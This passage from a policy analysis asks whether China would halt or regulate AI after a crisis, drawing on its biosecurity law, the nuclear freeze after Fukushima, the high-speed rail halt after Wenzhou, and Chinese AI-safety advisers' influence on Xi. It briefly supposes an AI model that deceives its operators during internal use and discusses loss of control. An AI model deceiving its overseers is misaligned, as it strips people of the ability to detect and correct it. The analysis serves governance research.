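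On 14 February 2020, three weeks after Wuhan was locked down, Xi told a meeting of top leaders that biosecurity should become part of national security and called for faster work on the law. By then the virus had killed more than 1,500 people. *China to fast-track biosecurity law in coronavirus aftermath*, by Cai and Zhuang, quotes a researcher who warned that the authorities would still need a way to coordinate the many agencies involved.

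The draft had its second reading on 26 April 2020 and was open for public comment from 3 May to 13 June (Jing, Li and Han 2020). The legislature adopted the law on 17 October 2020, and it came into force on 15 April 2021. The first two readings were 188 days apart, and adoption came 174 days after the second, so the pace did not change much after Xi spoke. Enkai Zhang nevertheless describes the process as expedited, and the draft could indeed have waited far longer for its second reading without Xi's intervention.

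COVID-19 had a clearer effect on the law's purpose. The law ended up covering epidemics, biotechnology, laboratories, genetic resources, invasive species, bioterrorism and biological weapons. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. According to China Justice Observer, only organisations legally established in China may do high- and medium-risk research, and they must first obtain approval or file a record. The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) also forbids individuals to buy or hold certain equipment and biological materials. Its later chapters promote the industry, with support for key technologies and more high-security laboratories.

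China Policy's *centralise biosecurity data and draft ethical principles* (2020) reports that a Chinese conservation foundation advised legislators drafting the biosafety law to pool monitoring data from every agency and track risks in real time. The final law provides for risk monitoring and information sharing. But the pandemic had given legislators a much stronger reason to include these measures, and no published record shows whether the foundation's advice changed the text.

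Scientists had more control over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten ethical principles for people who work in biology. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* traces them to a paper that China and Pakistan submitted to the treaty's 2016 review conference. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the partnership, a network of science academies, completed the guidelines in 2021 with advice from experts in more than 20 countries. China's UN ambassador sent them to the secretary-general that September.

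The guidelines are not binding, and they came after the Biosecurity Law, so they cannot have shaped it. Wang's *China proposes global code of conduct* describes their launch as part of Beijing's effort to play a larger role in global biosecurity during a dispute with the United States over the origins of COVID-19. Still, Chinese and American experts agreed on a text during that dispute.

### How long each rule took

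The lags below run from the day the event became widely known to the day the rule took effect. For COVID-19, the lag starts on 20 January 2020, when the government confirmed that the virus spread between people.

| Event | Form of evidence | Binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS leak, April 2004 | Incident at home without mass harm | Laboratory regulation, November 2004 | Just under 7 months |
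| Edited babies, November 2018 | Incident at home without mass harm | Genetic resources regulation, July 2019 | 7 months, from a draft submitted in 2016 |
| Edited babies, November 2018 | Incident at home without mass harm | Criminal provision, March 2021 | 27 months |
| Edited babies, November 2018 | Incident at home without mass harm | Clinical research regulation, May 2026 | 7 years and 5 months |
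| Lanzhou leak, December 2019 | Mass illness at home, few or no deaths | None specific to the leak | – |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Mass harm at home | Biosecurity Law, April 2021 | 15 months, from a draft already before the legislature |

Four events are too few for statistics, and only the 2004 regulation was both drafted after its event and in effect within a year. The other fast rule had already been drafted when its event occurred. Having a draft ready seems to save a lot of time. If so, the unofficial draft AI laws that Chinese scholars have written would be more important than their lack of legal force suggests.

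The clinical research regulation probably took so long for several reasons, including the pandemic and overlap with the rules on drugs. But it covered a field in which hospitals and companies hoped to make money, while almost nobody had a commercial interest in gene-edited babies. China might quickly ban one narrow and widely hated use of AI but take longer to regulate the development of powerful models in general.

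### What national security added, and what it hid

Making biosecurity a matter of national security gave it powerful sponsors. The party's National Security Commission, its highest body in this area, now oversees a coordination mechanism led by the National Health Commission that also includes the military and the ministries for science, agriculture and foreign affairs. In principle, a party commission can make the army and the city of Beijing cooperate, which the health ministry could not do in 2003. The new status probably also made criminal penalties easier to justify. Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* (2020) describes how legislators drafted new crimes to match the genetic resources regulation and the coming Biosecurity Law.

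The genetic resources regulation also restricts foreigners' access to Chinese samples and data. Foreign organisations, and Chinese companies under foreign control, may not collect or store samples by themselves. According to Covington's *Key Takeaways from China's Regulation on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2019), anyone who gives such data to a foreign party must deposit a copy with the government and may need to pass a security review. Fines can reach 10 million yuan or more, over 300 times what a clinic could be fined for producing an edited baby in 2018. If Beijing took a similar approach to AI, it could restrict foreign access to models and data first and deal with the models' own behaviour later.

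The loss of transparency is harder to measure. The Biosecurity Law leaves it to government bodies to announce major biosecurity incidents and forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false information about them. The Wuhan police used the same reasoning against Li Wenliang, though stopping hoaxes is a reasonable aim. Enkai Zhang writes that no law requires the state to publish detailed results of laboratory inspections, and that ethics boards send their annual reports only to the government. Joy Zhang argues that censorship in the He Jiankui case prevented a discussion of research ethics that China needed.

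Enkai Zhang also writes that China has had no severe medical biosecurity incident since the law passed, and that the worst reported cases involved smuggled blood samples from pregnant women. This may be true, but the absence of reported incidents is only weak evidence that the rules work. The Lanzhou authorities admitted to 203 infections when there were thousands, and to publish news of such a leak today, a journalist would have to defy a law that lets only officials announce it.

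### Does China legislate only after embarrassment?

The laboratory regulation followed a leak over which the CDC director lost his job, and the criminal provision followed a scandal that angered scientists around the world. Enkai Zhang describes China's whole biosafety system before 2020 as a passive response to crises.

China has often made biosafety rules without first having a disaster at home. Its first rules on laboratory strains, in 1985, borrowed from WHO and American manuals, and its 1993 rules on genetic engineering were also written without a domestic disaster. After the anthrax attacks in the United States in 2001, Beijing issued an urgent notice within weeks and a regulation on exports of dangerous biological agents the next year. The 2015 embryo experiment led to ministry rules within two years, and the legislature was already considering the Biosecurity Law when COVID-19 began.

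Embarrassment doesn't always lead to a rule either, as Lanzhou shows. Strict measures can also lapse. In 2012 the government halted all unapproved stem cell treatments, then a small industry, because hospitals were selling unproven ones to patients. Three years later, during a drive to reduce official approvals, it stopped requiring permission for the riskiest class of medical techniques.

Chinese ministries often write rules in response to expert argument or events abroad, while a scandal or disaster at home raises the penalties and the rule's legal rank. Enkai Zhang's lists of major measures contain two laws from the 1980s and 1990s, four from the next two decades and seven from 2020 to 2025. Research that could produce a gene-edited baby already carried the highest risk rating in 2017, but making one became a crime only after someone had done it.

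### Biosafety as a model for AI

China has no general law on AI, and Enkai Zhang compares its scattered AI rules to biotechnology regulation before the 2020s. Zhang recommends regulating AI in tiers, with stricter rules for greater risks, much as the Biosecurity Law treats research. The Chinese government has not adopted this proposal, though the national ethics committee already has a subcommittee for AI alongside those for medicine and the life sciences.

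Some of the 2004 laboratory rules would transfer to AI quite easily. The government could require companies to have outside experts review a new training method before using it on their most capable models, and to report dangerous incidents to a national ministry within hours. The reporting rule would shorten the chain that a warning from Shenzhen has to pass through. But outsiders would find it harder to discover an incident that an AI company failed to report than an unreported laboratory leak, which a hospital can discover.

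AI and biology also overlap. The 2025 regulation on clinical research excludes AI technologies that don't act on the body's cells or molecules and aren't based on biological principles. The main guidance on AI in medicine comes from ministries and has low legal rank. Enkai Zhang warns that a model trained to design harmless viruses for gene therapy could also help design a more dangerous one, and wants a separate law for such combinations of AI and biology.

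## Halts in prized industries: nuclear power after Fukushima and high-speed rail after Wenzhou

China's biosafety rules mostly restricted activities that mattered little to the economy, whereas the leadership wants much more AI. The closest precedents come from 2011, when China was building nuclear reactors and high-speed railways faster than any other country. Within five months, the government froze new approvals in both industries, first after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan and then after a high-speed train crash in Wenzhou.

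### Five days after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. At the time, China's government planned to raise its nuclear capacity from 10.8 gigawatts to 86 by 2020, according to Liu's *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants* (2011). A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. According to China Daily's *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (2012), some officials had expected as many as 40 new projects by 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants.

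Officials first said the accident would not affect these plans, according to ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*. But on 16 March the State Council, under Premier Wen Jiabao, ordered checks at every plant and suspended approvals until it had revised the safety standards. Builders had to stop work at once on any project that failed. Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011) shows that the State Council also declared all operating reactors safe before the checks had taken place. No other major nuclear state suspended approvals, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012).

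The government's own advisers had called for caution before Fukushima. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* recounts that in January 2011 the State Council Research Office warned that provinces and companies were too eager to build. The office wanted to limit capacity in 2020 to 70 gigawatts and build fewer reactors of older designs. It also wanted the safety regulator to grow from about 1,000 staff to more than four times that number by 2020. In March the target was still 86 gigawatts, but after Fukushima the government lowered it to 58 and insisted on newer designs. The accident seems to have made the government heed expert advice that had achieved little by itself, although the advice had had only two months to take effect.

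### What the nuclear halt left running

The suspension mainly affected reactors whose construction had not started. Work continued on about 25 others, and two of them came into operation before approvals resumed. The government held back four approved units that had no foundations and delayed an advanced gas-cooled reactor that was ready for its first concrete. Inspectors finished checking the operating plants after about three months and the construction sites by October 2011.

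The government resumed approving nuclear projects on 24 October 2012, after a 19-month halt. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* describes three restrictions that applied from then on. The government would approve only a "small number" of projects a year, whereas builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. New plants had to be on the coast, at least until 2015. They also had to use third-generation designs, which generally depend less on operators acting correctly in an accident. More than 50 reactors of an older type, the CPR-1000, had been at some stage of planning. Another 15 were already under construction, and those went ahead.

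The ban on inland plants has lasted far longer than the general halt. These plants would draw cooling water from rivers and lakes and discharge traces of radioactive waste into them. Jiang (2012), in *Inland projects suspended in wake of Fukushima*, reported that one state company had already moved equipment and staff from its site in Hunan to a coastal project. Bernardi and Huang (2024), in *China is building half of the world's new nuclear power*, count 185 cancelled inland reactors totalling 201 gigawatts, about twice the capacity of the American fleet. They infer these cancellations from years without progress, and many of the projects might not have gone ahead anyway, so the figure probably overstates Fukushima's effect.

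Approvals stopped again from 2016 to 2018, according to Caixin's *China's Booming Nuclear Sector Lobbies for Green Vouchers to Ensure Profits* (2024). The consultancy IHS Markit attributes this second freeze mainly to safety concerns. The pace has since recovered. Lin's *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (2026) reports that the State Council has approved 49 reactors since 2022. The latest eight, approved on 31 July 2026, are all in coastal provinces.

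### The crash at Wenzhou

On the evening of 23 July 2011, during a thunderstorm near the eastern city of Wenzhou, a fuse failed and a signal wrongly showed green. The faulty equipment had already stopped one high-speed train, but the dispatcher's screen showed the track as clear. The dispatcher let a second train proceed, and it ran into the back of the first. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

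Railway officials tried to reopen the line quickly. Workers buried the front carriage of the second train at the site, and services resumed within 72 hours, the period in which rescuers have the best chance of finding survivors. A railway employee told the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) that crews had buried the carriage to make room for heavy equipment under the viaduct, not to destroy evidence. The employee added that crews had also buried wreckage after a crash in 2008, but that time investigators had collected their evidence first. When reporters questioned the burial, the railway ministry's spokesman replied that he believed the explanation whether they did or not. The ministry dismissed him three weeks later.

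Passengers had begun posting from the wreck within minutes. Yu (2011), in *Micro blogs find their time is now*, counted 10 million messages about the crash in a week on Sina Weibo and 20 million on its main rival. Cooper (2011), in *China social media response to Wenzhou crash challenges censorship*, describes how most Chinese media, including some state-owned outlets, ignored propaganda officials' orders not to report on the causes.

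The anger had quick effects. Two days after the crash, workers dug the carriage back up. NDTV's *China bloggers evade censors to bare facts about train crash* reports that officials in Wenzhou had told lawyers not to take victims' cases without permission, but withdrew the order and apologised. Compensation for each death rose from a provisional 500,000 yuan to 915,000 within a week.

National measures took a little longer. The railway minister, Sheng Guangzu, apologised on 24 July, ordered two months of safety checks and sacked three regional officials. Wen went to Wenzhou on 28 July and promised an open inquiry. On 10 August the State Council cut the speed of the fastest trains from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour and that of slower trains by 40 or 50. Wang (2011) reported in *Bullet trains told to reduce speed* that the council also suspended approvals for new railways and ordered a safety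 review of approved projects that had not been started. The Associated Press (2011) reported that some factories also stopped making bullet trains.

Publicity seems to have mattered more than the number of deaths. The 2008 crash killed 72 people, more than the Wenzhou crash did. The Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains* describes the 2011 speed cut as the first across the network since 1997, so the 2008 crash had not led to one. Wenzhou involved high-speed rail, a national showpiece, and people could discuss it on Weibo, which did not exist in 2008.

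### The inquiry and the return to building

The investigators missed their deadline of 20 November, and state media criticised the delay. In their report, released on 28 December, they blamed serious design flaws in the signalling, poor management and a mishandled response to the lightning strike, and held 54 people responsible. One was the former railway minister Liu Zhijun, whom the government had already removed over corruption allegations, so blaming him did it little harm. Railway Gazette noted that the investigators discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults but did not say whether similar problems existed elsewhere. Sheng had said in August that the ministry had checked every section of track with the same signalling.

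Two days after the report came out, Xinhua announced the approval of a new high-speed line in Xi'an, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012). The freeze on approvals had therefore lasted less than five months.

Accounts of construction after the Wenzhou crash conflict. Occupational Health & Safety describes building at a "blistering pace" at the end of 2011, while TxDOT's *International High-Speed Rail System Summary*, which relies on a trade journal, reports that the crash brought construction to a stop. Caution was not the only reason for the slowdown. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, found that the railway ministry's debts had also slowed the work, and some lines may have stopped for lack of money.

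They also report that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly, but kept its plan for four north–south and four east–west main lines. The network is now several times as long as it was in 2011. The government abolished the railway ministry in March 2013, and Sheng became head of the state company that took over the trains.

### Comparing the two halts

| | Nuclear power after Fukushima | High-speed rail after Wenzhou |
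|---|---|---|
| Form of evidence | Incident abroad | Mass harm at home, on a small scale |
| Time until the State Council acted | 5 days | 18 days |
| Level of action | Halt, but only of new approvals | Halt of new approvals; binding speed limits on existing lines |
| Duration | 19 months; inland plants still excluded after 15 years | Under 5 months for approvals |

The halt in nuclear power after Fukushima came faster and lasted much longer than the halt in high-speed rail after Wenzhou, even though Fukushima killed nobody in China and the Wenzhou crash killed 40 people. The most likely reason is that a reactor accident can, at worst, make a whole region uninhabitable, while a train crash kills the people on the train. *The Future of Nuclear Power in China* (Hibbs 2018) suggests that Beijing worried the public would blame the party for a severe accident, and quotes a Chinese planning expert: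 "The more reactors we have, the greater our liability."

The nuclear halt after Fukushima supports the view that Beijing can act before mass harm occurs at home, as it did when it locked down Wuhan with an official death toll of 17. But Fukushima was a disaster that people in China watched live on television, so the halt is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a laboratory test.

Wen also chaired the meetings that made both decisions in 2011, before Xi came to power, and Xi's government may weigh such risks differently. But the second nuclear freeze happened under Xi, which suggests that the caution continued after Wen left office.

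### Pauses to protect the expansion?

A sceptic could argue that neither halt put safety ahead of growth. The government stopped approving new nuclear projects but let most construction continue, and it resumed approvals once the public had calmed down. On this view, the leaders knew that a serious accident in China could end the nuclear programme, so they slowed it down to save it. Chinese commentary at the time fits this reading. When nuclear approvals resumed, China Daily's *China's ok on nuclear bolsters emission cut* (2012) argued that nuclear power had room to grow because it supplied only 1.8 per cent of the country's electricity. A railway expert at a Beijing university said the speed cuts were good for the industry's long-term development.

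Nuclear safety standards did rise after Fukushima. The 2012 nuclear safety plan called for about 80 billion yuan of improvements at 41 reactors by 2015 and adopted international standards. The government also asked the public to comment on the plan, which was unusual in this field. The State Council Research Office had said that third-generation designs were about 100 times safer than their predecessors, based on engineers' estimates of accident probability. In July 2025 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency found significant progress in regulation, but warned that the regulator's staff had to keep up with the industry. Global Times' *China's environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026) reports that the environment ministry has since created separate departments to supervise the construction and operation of reactors.

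The halt also set back China's nuclear expansion. China had 51 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2020, against a target of 58, and about 62 in 2025, against a target of 70. Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026) attributes the shortfalls partly to disruption after Fukushima and partly to the pandemic. The evidence of lasting change in the railways is weaker and consists mainly of the lower speeds, the checks and a new office to supervise major projects.

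Both views are probably right. Beijing wanted to keep expanding, and safer designs were a way to do that. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would favour a short pause on the most dangerous kind of model, followed by better rules, rather than an end to the race for more capable systems.

### Why the halts were cheap, and whether an AI halt would be

Very few organisations had to obey the halts, since three or four state-owned companies built and ran nearly all of China's reactors and one ministry ran the railways. The party appoints the heads of these companies, and the largest nuclear builder publicly accepted the suspension on the day it began. China has dozens of AI developers, most of them private, with investors to repay and staff who could leave for foreign rivals. Beijing could probably make the biggest developers stop within days, since they depend on its goodwill. It would have much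 more trouble stopping small firms and anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

The permit system also made it easy for the government to halt nuclear growth. A nuclear company needs separate permits to choose a site, start construction, load fuel and operate the plant, so officials only had to stop issuing them. The closest equivalent in AI is the registration with the CAC that certain models need before public release. The CAC could freeze registrations immediately to keep new chatbots off the market. But by then a company has already trained its model and can use it internally, which is when a system that deceives its operators might first do harm. To halt training, the government would need to require a permit at an earlier stage, perhaps for the use of very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

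The accidents at Fukushima and Wenzhou were also obvious, so nobody had to persuade the Politburo that they had happened, and the public already understood why the government was acting. An AI accident could be just as obvious, for example if an agent shut down a city's power supply, but a test result would be far easier to dispute.

China was also able to manage for a while without the new nuclear plants and rail lines. Coal supplied most of its electricity, and the reactors already under construction kept the builders busy. If Beijing stopped only the training of more capable AI models, the immediate cost to the economy would likewise be small, because businesses could go on using the existing ones.

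The greatest difference between these cases and AI is foreign competition. In 2011 no country could use a Chinese pause to gain a decisive lead in reactors or trains. American and French companies were transferring reactor technology to China, and their own industry was heading into decline. In AI, Chinese models are already about seven months behind American ones on average. If Chinese developers made no progress for 19 months while American ones kept their current pace, the gap would grow to more than two years. A pause as short as the one on railway approvals would leave China about a year behind, which its leaders might accept after a frightening accident. A longer halt would be much easier for them to accept if the United States stopped as well.

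## How much expert advisers influence the leadership on AI

Two months before the Fukushima accident, State Council researchers advised building reactors more slowly, but the government lowered its target only after the accident. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so Chinese leaders who worry about catastrophic risk must have been persuaded largely by people who warn about it. Most of these warnings come from a small group of eminent scientists and policy scholars. It is much easier to show that they have access to officials than that the leadership has acted on their advice.

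### The advisers and what they fear

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiles the best-known experts, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three who get less attention abroad. Some of these experts think AI could wipe out humanity, while others worry mainly about the flaws of today's systems.

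| Adviser | Position | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua University; China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing | Without action, "we are going to be eliminated" |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; adviser to the State Council | People could lose control of AI irreversibly |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Head of an AI research institute at Tsinghua | Has signed statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI |
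| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Has warned the UN Security Council of possible extinction |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety lags behind capability and should advance at the same rate |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI | Expects human-level AI around 2045 and wants stronger defences |
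| Zhang Bo | A founder of AI research in China, at Tsinghua | Unreliable systems are an immediate worry, not a distant one |
| Gao Wen | Head of a laboratory in Shenzhen; lectured the Politburo in 2018 | Co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of human-level AI |
| Zheng Nanning | Xi'an Jiaotong University; lectured the Politburo in 2025 | AI is a double-edged sword |

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, often speaks for the group abroad. She wants the major powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks, but she also defends open-weight models, arguing that more people can find the faults in a model that is open to inspection. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with whom she has disagreed on this, has warned that releasing powerful open-weight models could end in catastrophe. Fu's view also suits China's AI industry.

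Others accept that loss of control is possible but consider it remote. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, published a report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the report ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority, below data leaks from chatbots, but still recommended long-term monitoring. Under this method, however, a danger that nobody has yet seen scores low no matter how bad it could be, and its score rises only when the danger is close.

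CAICT pays more attention to what it can measure. It tested 15 Chinese coding models and found that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

The advisers disagree about what to fear from AI. The 2021 paper that Gao and Huang wrote with five others listed machine consciousness that people cannot control as a source of danger. But Zheng has for years named machine self-awareness and emotions among the great challenges that AI researchers should solve.

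Logogram argues that most of these experts' statements on AI are sincere, because experts have room to speak where the leadership has not settled its view. Many also made the statements in Chinese, at events with only Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to mislead foreigners. Some doubt is still reasonable, since few Chinese experts would openly contradict the party, some repeat messages that officials have given them, and some may want to belong to an international circle of farsighted scientists.

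Advisers' concern about AI risk has not always led to much safety research. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou's laboratory has produced some of the best in China, including a framework for managing frontier risks that it wrote with Concordia AI in 2025.

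### How outsiders trace influence

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi reads about AI or whom he consults, so researchers rely on indirect signs. The most visible signs are lectures to the Politburo. An anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk found it encouraging that both men who had lectured on AI, Gao and Zheng, had also spoken about its risks.

But a lecturer has little freedom. According to ChinaTalk, party officials choose the expert and then work on the text to fit the leader's priorities, sometimes for three months and with up to three rehearsals. So the choice of Zheng is better evidence of what Xi already wanted to hear than of what Zheng taught him.

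Academics also compete with insiders for these invitations. People's Daily Online's list of study sessions names 20 lecturers between October 2022 and April 2026. By a rough count, eight came from universities and the rest from party, government and military bodies or state research academies. Xue Lan has lectured three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, but never on AI.

A seat on a drafting committee is better evidence of influence, because members can change the text. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee that published non-binding ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. The CAC's measures on generative AI are binding, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points to an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan discusses how experts shaped changes to them.

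Experts who shape a rule do not necessarily make it stricter. Singer and colleagues note that the final July 2023 version of the generative AI measures was less restrictive than the draft and gave development the same weight as safety. Outsiders rarely learn which committee member proposed which sentence, so it's hard to say whether the safety-minded experts prevailed.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, and Singer and colleagues relied on dozens of them. But advisers who talk to foreign researchers have reasons to exaggerate their influence, and anyone who really influences Xi has good reasons to keep quiet.

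The remaining method is to look for experts' phrases in official texts. Researchers have applied it most to CnAISDA, the network that several of these advisers helped create.

### How CnAISDA came about

Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to years of manoeuvring by well-connected experts. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s, but the idea became respectable largely through events abroad. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China joined other countries at Bletchley Park in England in declaring that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

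After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit, some Chinese experts began to want one too, and several said so on a panel in Beijing in June 2024. The next month, a major party meeting called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed the title.

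The government avoided choosing one institution over the others. CnAISDA, launched alongside an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, brought together Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and several others. It had no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year.

The founders of China's AI safety institute seem to have designed it for a foreign audience. Its website was only in English, and just before the launch DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found only a few mentions of it on Chinese social media. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

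According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues attribute this support mainly to Beijing's wish to take part in international discussions. The experts got their institute when the leadership had to give up almost nothing for it and it let China join those discussions. Like the scientists behind the 863 Program in 1986, they were asking for something the leadership could easily want.

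### Did its words reach Xi?

In Paris, CnAISDA circulated a document that called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Two months later, at a Politburo session, Xi described AI's risks as unprecedented and called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership's thinking. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Singer made the stronger claim that CnAISDA was gaining meaningful influence.

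The match is weaker in Chinese. The Chinese version of the Paris document does not mention thresholds and calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems. It shares little with Xi's remarks beyond that widely used term, and the official summary of those remarks did not connect the warnings with catastrophe.

Routine phrasing could explain the overlap. Two Concordia AI researchers point out in the forum that similar mechanisms had already appeared in the 2021 ethical norms and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. But Xue's committee published the 2021 norms, and emergency management is one of Xue's subjects, so experts may still have supplied the language, years before CnAISDA existed. It is now a stock formula, and Xi used it again in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026.

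The dates are also weak evidence that the experts influenced the leadership. If a study session takes about three months to prepare, officials began work on this one around January, before the launch in Paris. They could have consulted the same experts privately by then, but in that case the order in which the two texts came out would not show whether the experts had any influence.

Xi's staff and CnAISDA's experts could also have drawn on the same foreign sources. Chinese officials had attended the Bletchley summit, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous risks.

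Singer's other evidence is Xi's description of AI as a public good, a phrase that Chinese and Western scientists had used in a joint statement in Venice in 2024. Xue was the lead author of an earlier report that called AI safety a global public good. ChinaTalk notes that Xi was talking about AI itself, not its safety, and said "international" where the scientists had said "global". Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed the phrase, but he used it in a passage about helping developing countries, where it sounds more like an offer to share Chinese technology.

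Leaders may also favour experts for reasons unrelated to safety. Xi's public letter of praise to Yao in 2024, which ChinaTalk counts as a good sign, honoured Yao's scientific career. Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua has also trained people for some of China's leading AI start-ups. Xi therefore had good reason to praise him even if he had never heard Yao's views on the risk of human extinction from AI.

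The overlap in wording is only weak evidence that the experts influenced Xi's remarks, because officials use this kind of language so often. Suppose the overlap had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the experts had influenced him and a 60 per cent chance if they had not. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of influence at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. Both inputs are guesses, but the result would rise well above 50 per cent only if officials were unlikely to use the phrase on their own.

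A more unusual proposal would better test how much experts influence the leadership. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit legal power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that carry extreme risks. If a draft law included that power, the match would be hard to attribute to routine phrasing. But Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers don't yet agree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

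### Expertise without authority

Even an adviser whom Xi admires cannot compel a company to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on planned AI safety talks between the US and Chinese governments, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which people who know how to test frontier models often have no power over them, while the people in charge lack that expertise.

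CnAISDA does not test models, though some of its members do. The most capable of them is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its results automatically affect the regulator's decisions. The laboratory also builds its own models, so competitors would have good reason to object if it got such powers. Zhang Linghan says in her interview that China's regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on their prompt reports to the government. Prompt reporting failed in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak.

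The advisers' closest official ties are with diplomats. The foreign ministry relies heavily on Xue's institute, where Fu Ying is honorary dean, but the ministry has no authority over the agencies that regulate AI at home.

Those agencies can host experts without listening to them. In November 2025 Zeng Yi co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report warned of threats to human survival and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

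Business leaders have more direct access. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Li Qiang and Xi. Foreign executives have access too. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, discussed AI governance in October with a board chaired by Tim Cook, long the head of Apple. Some Chinese scientists hold real power, but their job is to build AI. Huang Ru, for example, a microelectronics specialist and vice chair of the NDRC, works on chips and computing infrastructure.

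The security services have their own view of AI's dangers. In a September 2026 article in a magazine published by the CAC, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen warned of hostile forces spreading political rumours cheaply and of software that finds weaknesses in computer systems. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC and the security agencies to reach top leaders quickly, because Cai Qi oversees the cyberspace system. If Chen's ministry took up the risk of losing control of AI, the idea would gain a far more powerful sponsor than CnAISDA, but officials might then treat it mainly as foreign sabotage.

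Two visitors to the World AI Conference in July 2026 formed different impressions of how much the experts had achieved. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information, and he expects proposals about losing control of AI to get little support. Triolo thinks the official meaning of "safety" is starting to widen, and reports a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Both could be right if the experts have influenced Xi's statements on AI more than regulators' actions.

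Zhong Nanshan was decisive early in the pandemic, in January 2020, because Beijing had sent his team to answer an urgent question and then acted on the answer. There is no public sign that anyone has sent Yao or Zhou Bowen to inspect China's leading AI developers and report on whether their models are safe. If Beijing did ask, the answer would probably take longer than the two days Zhong's team needed. Infections among doctors were hard to dismiss, but Yao and CAICT could examine the same deceptive model and disagree about how urgent the problem was.

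### New bodies and better tests in 2026

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for international work on AI safety. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of that organisation, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. It focuses on training and infrastructure for developing countries, and CnAISDA has so far kept its role in talks about frontier risks.

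Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao named misuse, loss of control over long periods and "cognitive erosion" as three main risks. Yao also presented Tsinghua's work on automated tests for frontier models.

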